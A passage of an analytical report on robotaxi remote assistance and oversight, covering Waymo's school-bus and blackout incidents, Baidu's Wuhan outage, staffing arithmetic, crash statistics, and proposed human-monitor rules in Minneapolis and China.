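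Even 4% may be too high when children could be crossing and the car could wait a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, or make the car wait unless its own evidence also suggests that the bus is not loading. Either rule would cause some needless delays.

The incident therefore shows that the car does not always filter out bad advice. It may still be true that the car won't follow advice into an obstacle it can see, and it might still have braked if a child had stepped into the road. But the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus because a child may appear too late for braking.

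Koopman describes an earlier case in San Francisco in which an agent told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and was involved in a collision with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously injured. Two cases aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Waymo would have to publish how often agents give wrong answers and how often the car rejects them.

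### Are remote assistants drivers?

Koopman argues that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is in some sense a driver, whatever the company calls them. If a person in the car had decided to enter the junction on red, that person would take the blame.

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo called the agents' advice just one additional input to the car. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input, because in modern cars a computer decides how much power to send to the wheels. He suggests that a Waymo asking for help could count as a Level 2 car for a few tens of seconds, with the human sharing the driving, before it returns to Level 4.

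Others compare remote agents to people who support drivers without driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, says the job resembles air traffic control more than remote driving. Miller adds that a car is well designed if it requests help when uncertain, because otherwise it would have to freeze or guess.

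Waymo prefers to compare its remote assistance to phoning a friend. McNamara, a former Navy pilot, rejects the analogy with aircraft dispatch because dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while Waymo's agents answer one question and move on. That difference also weakens the comparison with air traffic controllers, who watch the aircraft in their airspace whether or not a pilot calls.

The Level 2 label does not fit well either, because an agent who answers a question about a bus has no brake pedal and, unlike a Level 2 driver, does not have to watch the road. The agent in Austin was giving remote assistance, as Shi and colleagues define it, because the car still did the driving.

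However, Koopman is right about responsibility. Air traffic controllers don't fly aircraft, but a wrong instruction from one can cause a collision, so people treat their work as important to safety. Agents' work should be treated the same way. It makes sense to regulate their training, workload and error rates even if the law never calls them drivers. Koopman also warns against blaming every crash on low-ranking remote workers, which would repeat what happened to the operator in Tempe.

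### Errors that prompt no request

In Austin the car at least knew that it was unsure. A car that is confidently wrong sends no request.

| | The car is sure | The car is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The car is right** | It drives on safely | It asks, and loses a little time |
| **The car is wrong** | It drives on, and nobody knows | It asks, and a person may correct it |

Remote staff can prevent harm only in the bottom right-hand cell. Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents belong in the bottom left. In two of his examples, cars from different companies drove into wet concrete because their software did not recognise the construction site. In another, a car from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, hit a pedestrian and then dragged her as it tried to pull over without waiting for remote help.

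Some simple arithmetic shows where improvement would help most. If the car recognises a share *r* of its dangerous mistakes in time to ask, and agents correct a share *c* of those, the share that gets through is:

1 − *r* × *c*

If the car recognised 90% of its mistakes and agents corrected 99% of those, about 11% of all its mistakes would go uncorrected. Perfect agents would reduce that only to 10%, however many there were. If the car recognised 99% of its mistakes and agents still corrected 99% of those, only about 2% would go uncorrected.

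Making the car request help at a lower level of uncertainty would catch more mistakes. But the car would also request help more often when it was right, which would require more staff and delay more passengers, so companies have a commercial reason to keep the threshold high. A lower threshold would still miss errors made when the software registers no uncertainty.

A request for remote help is also useless if the car detects its error late. Koopman estimates that a person who joins in the middle of an emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it and react.

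Austin's other school-bus incidents show another way people can find such errors. The city's school district has reported more than 20 violations by Waymo cars, some recorded by cameras on the buses. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In these cases, the school district supervised the cars, days or weeks after the event, and Waymo's engineers were responsible for correcting the errors.

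That slower kind of oversight has not fully worked either. Five incidents happened in November after an earlier update, and more happened after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one as late as March 25. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

On November 17, 2026, Waymo said it had halted freeway rides across the United States after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026) reports that the state imposed the ban because cars had entered work zones. More remote agents would have made no difference if the cars drove in without asking for help.

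### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo publishes a running comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver on board.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
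| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The percentage for the worst crashes implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. These numbers are small, but the gap is much too large to be luck.

Waymo counts every crash its cars had in these categories, whoever was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for unreported ones, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two categories for unreported crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

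*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar result. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all these crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample.

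The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the institute's study. The study includes no freeway driving, and driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's own data also show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and a pedestrian's risk of injury when hit depends little on whether the car is occupied.

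These figures are strong evidence that a car can be safer than an ordinary driver without having its own human supervisor. Waymo achieved them with dozens of cars per agent, and the agents were not watching for danger.

Waymo's record mainly measures the car's own driving, since agents do not help with emergency braking or steering. It is much weaker evidence of what the agents contribute, and it can't show whether 70 agents are enough or whether half as many would do. Answering that would require comparing what cars do after receiving advice with what they do in similar situations without it, broken down by how long the cars waited. Waymo has the logs to make this comparison but has not published one.

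The crash figures also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance. They don't include the incident in Austin when a Waymo passed the school bus, because the car hit nobody.

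## Fleet-wide stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Designers usually want a driverless car to stop when it gets into difficulty, but stopped cars have themselves caused trouble in two cities. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's cars waiting at dark traffic lights for remote staff who could not keep up. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan.

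### Why a car in difficulty stops

A Level 4 car has no driver to hand over to, so when it can't safely continue, it must reach what SAE International's standard calls a minimal risk condition on its own. It typically slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights, according to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026). This design is based on the assumption that a car is less dangerous when it moves less, which is often true. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and a car whose sensors have failed becomes more dangerous the further it drives.

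But a stopped car is also an obstacle, and Tandon and colleagues point out that the design relies on everyone else being able to adapt. The harm depends on where the car stops, how long it stays and who needs to get past. It may delay nobody on a wide, quiet street, but on a fast road another vehicle may hit it from behind.

In March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A police officer had to climb into the car and drive it away.

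Pulling over can also cause harm. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. The robotaxi then ran over her and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*) as it tried to pull over. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations. Always stopping on the spot would have prevented the dragging, and always clearing the lane would have kept the Waymo in Austin from blocking the ambulance, but neither rule would have prevented both.

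In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes his four-year push to add a minimum standard to SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify. He thinks a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it waits for remote help by simply pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. The comparison with a human driver is a useful test because it covers whether stopping there was sensible, as well as whether the car avoided a collision.

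### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began with a fire at a PG&E substation. Fortune reported that the blackout affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

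Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident found five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes and said people had to move more than 60 of the cars manually.

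That is about two stoppages for each of the 829 cars, or one for every four or five dark signals crossed. Some of the stoppages may have been ordinary gridlock that also held up human drivers. The 7,000 crossings are also hard to interpret, because Waymo does not say how many needed an agent's confirmation.

A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. San Francisco cited three events in a state filing in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said its records could not give a complete picture.

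Waymo suspended its service in the area that evening. It told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon. Koopman told Fortune that the software in the cars did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. It is hard to judge how late Waymo acted, because in early January the company would not give a timeline or the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

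Before Waymo published its account, Smith wondered whether the power cut had disabled the wireless link or the cars had rejected the agents' advice. Smith also suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's account confirms that its staff fell behind, but doesn't show whether poor sorting made the delays worse. It could have, because some robotaxis were blocking others, and helping a car at the back would have achieved nothing until somebody freed the one in front.

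### How the queue grows

Waymo has not disclosed its request rates, so this example combines its February 2026 figures of 3,000 cars and 70 agents with invented request rates and answer times. If each answer takes one minute, the agents can handle 70 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute, which the team can handle.

Chance alone would rarely overload this team. If the cars asked for help independently, the number of requests per minute would be between about 36 and 64 in 95% of minutes. But a blackout creates correlated demand, in which many machines need help at the same time for the same reason. If each car asks every half-hour, 100 requests arrive each minute, 30 more than the agents can handle, and 1,800 are waiting after an hour.

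That total assumes requests keep arriving at the same rate. But a car stuck at one junction can't drive to the next and ask again, so requests would slow down as more cars stopped. With that slowdown, about 780 cars would be stopped after an hour, and the number would level off at about 900, nearly a third of the fleet.

The table shows where the queue would level off at different rates, with the same 70 agents.

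| How often each moving car asks | Requests a minute at first | Cars stopped once the queue levels off | How long each stop lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 50 | About 50 | 1 minute |
| Every 30 minutes | 100 | 900 | 13 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 200 | 1,950 | 28 minutes |
| Every 10 minutes | 300 | 2,300 | 33 minutes |

From the first row to the second, the request rate only doubles, but each stop lasts 13 times as long. A team can therefore seem comfortably staffed for months and still be close to its limit. Emergencies may also slow each answer, because the scenes are more confusing. If answers took two minutes, the agents could clear only 35 requests a minute and would fall behind even at the ordinary rate.

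Trouble in one city can overload agents who serve several. Suppose all 829 cars were in the blacked-out part of San Francisco at once, and the other 2,171 cars in the fleet each kept asking for help once an hour. The cars outside the blackout would take up 36 of the 70 answers available each minute. The queue would then grow if the cars in the blackout each asked more often than about once every 25 minutes. A car in a city centre may reach a traffic light every minute or two, so the queue would grow even if each car asked for help at only a small share of the lights.

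### The Wuhan outage

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is the largest in China. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, Wuhan police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said the outage affected at least 100 cars, Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported. Police said nobody was injured, although videos online showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

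One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after half an hour the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

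Other passengers had varying results with the same system. One reached an employee within seconds and then walked away from the car. Another pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and the passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. That account comes from 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the service's later return.

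The police blamed a "system failure", which leaves open what failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. The recorded message about the network supports this, as does the fact that Lu's car could still drive itself out of the way once the emergency system responded. But this is an informed guess, and a faulty software update, for example, could also stop many cars at once.

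Later reports have not settled the question. On April 2 an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings and corrective measures. In September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). No official findings appear to have come out since.

### The permit freeze

The outage led to restrictions beyond Wuhan. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that three national agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements and improve monitoring. Regulators also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so companies could not add robotaxis, begin new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's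 rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

The freeze has ended, although permits returned gradually. Regulators completed an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

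Apollo Go's return to Wuhan has taken longer. In August, people could book cars again in three districts, though users in one of them waited a long time without getting a ride. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported in late November that Apollo Go was running road tests in one development zone. Local officials described the tests as preparation for restoring commercial service in stages.

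### Too few helpers or a shared fault

In San Francisco the cars could still drive and Waymo could still reach them, but too few people were available to answer their questions. More agents, quicker answers or fewer questions would each have shortened the queue. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, more agents would have made little difference there. China's guidelines call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, but even one officer per car couldn't help if all the cars relied on the same broken connection.

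The two failures also give different amounts of warning. A company can see a queue lengthening and suspend service before stopped cars fill the streets. When a system that every car uses breaks down, all the affected cars may stop within seconds, so the company has to prevent the fault beforehand or make sure each car can cope with it alone.

Tests of a single car might not reveal either weakness. In trials, with an agent always free to answer, a car could get through thousands of intersections with dark traffic signals, then get stuck when hundreds of other cars requested help at the same time.

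One disaster could also cause both failures. An earthquake might put out traffic lights across a city and damage its mobile networks, so that more cars would need remote help when it was harder to reach. Koopman told Insurance Journal that San Francisco's blackout was "just a shot across the bow". Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and sudden changes in driving conditions.

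### Asking less often

Waymo responded mainly by making its cars request fewer confirmations. It had introduced these confirmations during early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began sending the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example with 100 requests a minute, halving the requests would return the load to its ordinary level without adding agents.

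This approach suits situations where many cars need help for the same reason at once, because they can often share an answer. One person can confirm that the lights are out across a district and tell every car there, although any mistake that person makes will also reach every car.

Dropping the checks also lets errors through if agents were catching them. When traffic signals are out, some drivers take turns and others push through, so a car that no longer checks with an agent may sometimes go when it should have waited. Waymo could publish how often an agent's answer changed what a car did at a dark signal. A low figure would show that most of the checks had been overly cautious.

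The update also addresses a cause Waymo now knows about. Wildfire smoke or flooding would raise different questions, which could also arrive all at once. KQED reported that at a March 2026 hearing, members of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors doubted that the company's promised changes were enough.

### Stopping in better places

Waymo's instruction to pull over and park helped clear the streets, but it came after the congestion had started. An earlier order would have worked better, but the cars would still have needed somewhere to park, and hundreds of them looking for a space at once can cause new obstructions. Tandon and colleagues describe how several driverless cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

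A central system could assign each car its own parking place and move the car at the front of a jam first. That would also address the problem Smith observed of robotaxis trapping one another. But the system would depend on the wireless link, so each car would also need to be able to find a reasonable stopping place by itself.

China is moving towards such a requirement. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, describes the version of a new national safety standard that its drafters finished in June. That version allows remote assistance, but a car may not depend on it to drive. If the connection or the remote help fails, the car must stop safely using its own systems. China released the standard in August, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). How much it would help in another outage like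 Wuhan's depends on whether inspectors accept a stop in a traffic lane as safe, the gap Smith wants to close in SAE's definition.

### Calling in more staff

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone experiment on waiting times, told Insurance Journal that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. In the example with 100 requests a minute, a company would need more than 100 agents to keep up. It would need about 143 to keep each agent busy less than 70% of the time, the level at which performance tends to suffer.

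Keeping twice the usual staff on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive, but reserves can help even if they arrive late. If another 70 agents joined after the first hour, they would clear the queue of 780 cars in less than 15 minutes. A company could train office staff for this role. Confirming that a junction is clear is simpler than planning a route through roadworks, so the training might not take long.

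A company should not assign all its extra staff to the cars, because a dispatcher trying to clear the way for a fire engine should not have to wait behind routine requests. It could reserve some people for the emergency hotline, or move the blocking car to the front of the queue when a dispatcher calls.

### Putting fewer cars on the road

A company can also reduce the load by withdrawing cars, as Zoox already does. If each car needs help every half-hour, 70 agents can keep up with at most 2,100 cars, or about 1,500 if the agents are to have some spare time. Suspending service early, as Koopman advises, also reduces the load, and it is easier to prevent a queue than to clear one once streets are blocked.

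A rule set in advance would make an early suspension more likely. For example, a company might agree to stop accepting new trips in a city once the average wait for an agent exceeded one minute. Managers would then not have to weigh lost fares against a worsening traffic jam while still working out what had happened.

Koopman and Cummings also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. This seems better than a simple cap. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that California should limit self-driving cars to 5% of the state's ride-hailing vehicles. That would reduce the number of cars that could get stuck, but a company with good emergency plans would face the same limit as one with none.

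Withdrawing cars can also do harm, because people may need them most in an emergency. During the blackout, the resident who found five Waymos outside his apartment was taking an Uber with a human driver to the airport because his train station was closed. In a city that had come to depend on driverless cars, a suspension could leave some people with no way to travel. Smith and Wansley say emergency plans should cover that dependence, among other things.

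### Letting first responders move the car

When the other measures fail, somebody at the scene has to move the car. The officer in Austin needed nearly a minute to do this. At that pace, moving 60 cars would take about an hour, plus the time needed to reach each one. Gioino reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

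Manual control is most useful when a single car is blocking an ambulance, and it could work without a wireless link. An officer under pressure has to be able to use it quickly, but a control that anyone could operate would invite theft. A physical key or a code for emergency services might solve that problem, provided the car could check it without contacting the company. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Training makes the procedure more familiar, but crews still have to carry it out.

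Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan can establish whom a dispatcher should call and how an officer can take control of a car. To be of much use in a blackout, it also needs targets the state can check, such as time limits for answering the hotline and clearing a blocked lane.

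## Laws that require a human for each vehicle or every three

An emergency plan lets the company decide how many people it needs. Some lawmakers would rather set a number that an inspector can check by counting, either one person in every vehicle or one remote supervisor for every three vehicles.

### The Minneapolis proposal

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed putting a "safety monitor" in every robotaxi. The monitor would be a licensed driver with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would earn at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). Companies would also need a city licence (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*), and the rules would take effect in October 2027.

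The council passed the ordinance on October 1 and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, as Longworth reports in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Two weeks later, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. Supporters say they will try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The council in neighbouring St. Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules.

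Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Waymo called it a "de facto ban". The company tests cars in the city with people behind the wheel but does not yet carry customers there.

It is unclear whether Minneapolis can impose such a rule. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars, and most of its traffic law assumes that someone is in the car to take responsibility. Some council members think this leaves companies free to operate without a driver, but Scott Dibble, a state senator drafting legislation, thinks it prevents them. Two state bills would have settled the question in opposite ways. *H. F. No. 4216* (Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues, 2026) would have required a licensed "human safety operator" in the driver's seat and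 set up a board to study the effects on labour and small businesses. It stalled in March (KAXE, *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee*, 2026). A rival bill would have stopped cities from setting their own limits or fees (Mass Transit, *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles*).

### Protecting jobs and protecting the public

Robin Wonsley, one of the ordinance's sponsors, gave two reasons for it: driverless taxis could put thousands of rideshare drivers out of work, and in other cities they had caused traffic jams, obstructed first responders and passed stopped school buses. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, thinks protecting jobs was the larger motive. Council members had announced the plan in June alongside labour groups and rideshare drivers, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis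 Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* (2026).

Unions also combine arguments about jobs and safety. The Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Rogelberg reports that unions representing rideshare drivers say robotaxis take trips from their members without making roads safer, because the cars can't cope with severe weather, road hazards or disrupted traffic.

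The safety and jobs arguments differ on when the requirement should end. A safety requirement should end once the cars are safe enough without a monitor, while one meant to protect jobs should last as long as the jobs need protecting, even if no monitor ever prevents a crash. Protecting livelihoods is a legitimate aim, but a city could also pursue it by charging a fee on each driverless ride and paying the money to drivers who lose work. The monitor rule protects current drivers mainly by keeping robotaxis away. If the companies came anyway, the rule would replace driving jobs with monitoring jobs, which might pay less.

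A ban would hurt some residents. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the council that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly, and he wonders whether his disability is the reason. He said he might choose a driverless car if he could.

### What a person in the car can do

A person in the driver's seat can move a stopped car immediately, without a wireless link. That would have helped the ambulance crew in Austin and the San Francisco drivers stuck behind stalled Waymos, and it might also have helped the passengers stranded in Wuhan. Because the cars had already stopped, a licensed driver who had been daydreaming could still have driven them away. This makes moving stopped cars a better argument for a monitor than emergency braking, which requires watching the road without a lapse.

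Monitors would prevent some crashes too, but the experiments on attention suggest they would miss many of the rare errors they were there to catch. The operator in Tempe was licensed and sat in the driver's seat with full controls, but did not prevent the crash. Phoenix Stremski, a Tesla owner, told the Minneapolis hearing that her car had once started to drive into a 15-foot ditch. She regularly takes over in difficult conditions, so she gets practice that a monitor in a more reliable car would not.

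A monitor rule could also cause crashes if it kept safer cars off the road. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose Waymo achieved the same rate in Minneapolis and monitors prevented half of its remaining injury crashes. If a share *f* of the robotaxi miles went back to ordinary human drivers because of the rule, the number of injury crashes per million miles would be:

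3.77 × *f* + 0.335 × (1 − *f*)

This exceeds 0.67 once *f* is greater than about 10%, and the rule would then cause more injury crashes than it prevented. Critics who call the rule a ban expect it to remove far more than a tenth of the miles. The result depends heavily on how safe Waymo's cars are assumed to be. If snow and ice made them only as safe as human drivers, a monitor who prevented half the crashes would be worth having no matter how many miles the rule displaced. The case for a monitor is therefore strongest when a company enters a city whose conditions are new to its cars.

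### Proving that the monitor can leave

In *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* (2023), Frank Mütze, a vehicle safety specialist at the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, argued that driverless cars need a professional backup driver until they are proven safer than human drivers. He said that no company had yet shown this. Waymo's record since then comes close to showing it in the cities where it has driven most, but that record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, or how safe driverless cars would be in a Minneapolis winter.

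Showing that driverless cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers could take decades with a small fleet in one city. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, they would have about three such crashes in 14 million miles, and the chance of having none would be about 5%. A company would therefore need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that its true rate was lower. Waymo began testing in the Twin Cities with fewer than 10 cars. Ten cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need nearly 30 years to cover that distance.

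Regulators can get an answer sooner by counting all injury crashes. Human drivers have one about every 265,000 miles, so 800,000 miles without any would give the same confidence. Regulators could also use a company's record from other cities and require local testing only for conditions that differ, such as snow.

The monitor complicates all of these tests because the crashes a monitor prevents don't appear in the record. A car that would have hit ten people can have a perfect record if the monitor braked each time. To measure how safe the car is without the monitor, a company has to record every intervention and simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

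### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla has run its robotaxi service both with and without human monitors in the car. When the service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee in the front passenger seat could tell the car to stop or pull over but had no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla later moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that used freeways. By February 2026, some of the cars had no monitor on board, though remote operators still supported them, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

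A monitor in the passenger seat would not have satisfied the Minneapolis ordinance. The monitor could have stopped a car about to enter a flooded road. But if the car drifted into oncoming traffic, someone would have needed to steer it, because stopping could have left it in the path of another vehicle.

Comparing Tesla's crash rates with and without monitors would not reliably show whether monitors prevent crashes, because the company chooses which cars run alone. It would make sense for Tesla to start with the easiest routes and the newest software, so those cars could have fewer crashes even if monitors were useful. The number of crashes is also likely to be small at first. Suppose the cars with monitors had 10 crashes in a million miles, and the cars without them had two in 100,000 miles. The second rate is twice the first, but with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from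 a quarter of the first rate to seven times it.

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers are also disputed. Federal rules require companies to report even minor crashes that involve automated driving, so comparing those reports with police reports of human crashes makes robotaxis look worse. A monitor's interventions make them look better. The federal reports also don't include total miles driven, so outsiders have to get the mileage from the company or estimate it. In 2025 Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, which made it harder to judge who had caused them.

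Tesla could provide more useful evidence by publishing how often monitors stopped its cars, why, and what would have happened otherwise, according to simulations. If monitors often made necessary stops, that would have been a strong reason to keep them. If necessary stops were rare, the monitors were either unneeded or missing errors, and only a separate review of the driving could show which.

### China's limit of three cars per supervisor

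China adopted nationwide staffing requirements in November 2023, in the Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*. The number of people required depends on what the vehicle carries and how automated it is.

| Vehicle | Person required |
|---|---|
| Bus or coach | One driver or safety officer on board |
| Goods vehicle | A safety officer on board, "in principle" |
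| Taxi with conditional or high automation | One safety officer on board |
| Taxi with full automation | Remote officers allowed, with at least one for every three taxis |

A taxi company can use remote officers only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. The officers must know the routes and be able to take control in an emergency. Local authorities may impose stricter requirements.

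Taken literally, the guidelines would require a person in almost every robotaxi. They refer to a national scale, broadly similar to SAE's, on which high automation is Level 4 and full automation is Level 5. Today's robotaxis are Level 4. In practice, Chinese cities have allowed Level 4 taxis to run without that person under local rules for testing and demonstration, and have applied the remote limit to them.

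*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes how two cities apply the limit. Shanghai's rules, in force since October 30, require one remote officer for each empty car, though a company can apply to have one officer cover up to three. If a car breaks down, the company must get someone to it within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, in Guangdong, has required at least one officer for every three cars since September. Its remote officers need 40 hours of training and 50 hours of practice controlling test vehicles remotely.

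The newer rules in Shanghai and Jiangmen show that China's requirement of one human for every three vehicles still applies in at least part of the country. Shanghai starts with a stricter requirement of one human per vehicle. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) states that China has loosened the 1:3 requirement, which may be true of some cities. Regulators have had little reason to relax it since the Wuhan outage in March.

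The rules also have to define who counts as a supervisor. The ministry wants officers who can take control of the car. At the robotaxi company Pony.ai, remote assistants review a situation and send guidance but never control the vehicle directly, as an employee explains in KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. They also call passengers about seat belts and forgotten earphones. If a company could count these assistants as safety officers, it could meet the ratio with people who cannot stop a car and who have other duties during their shift.

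### The 2026 vehicle standard

China's newer rules put more of the responsibility on the vehicle and its maker. The country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems takes effect in July 2027. The systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests, and outside organisations then run their own tests to confirm the results.

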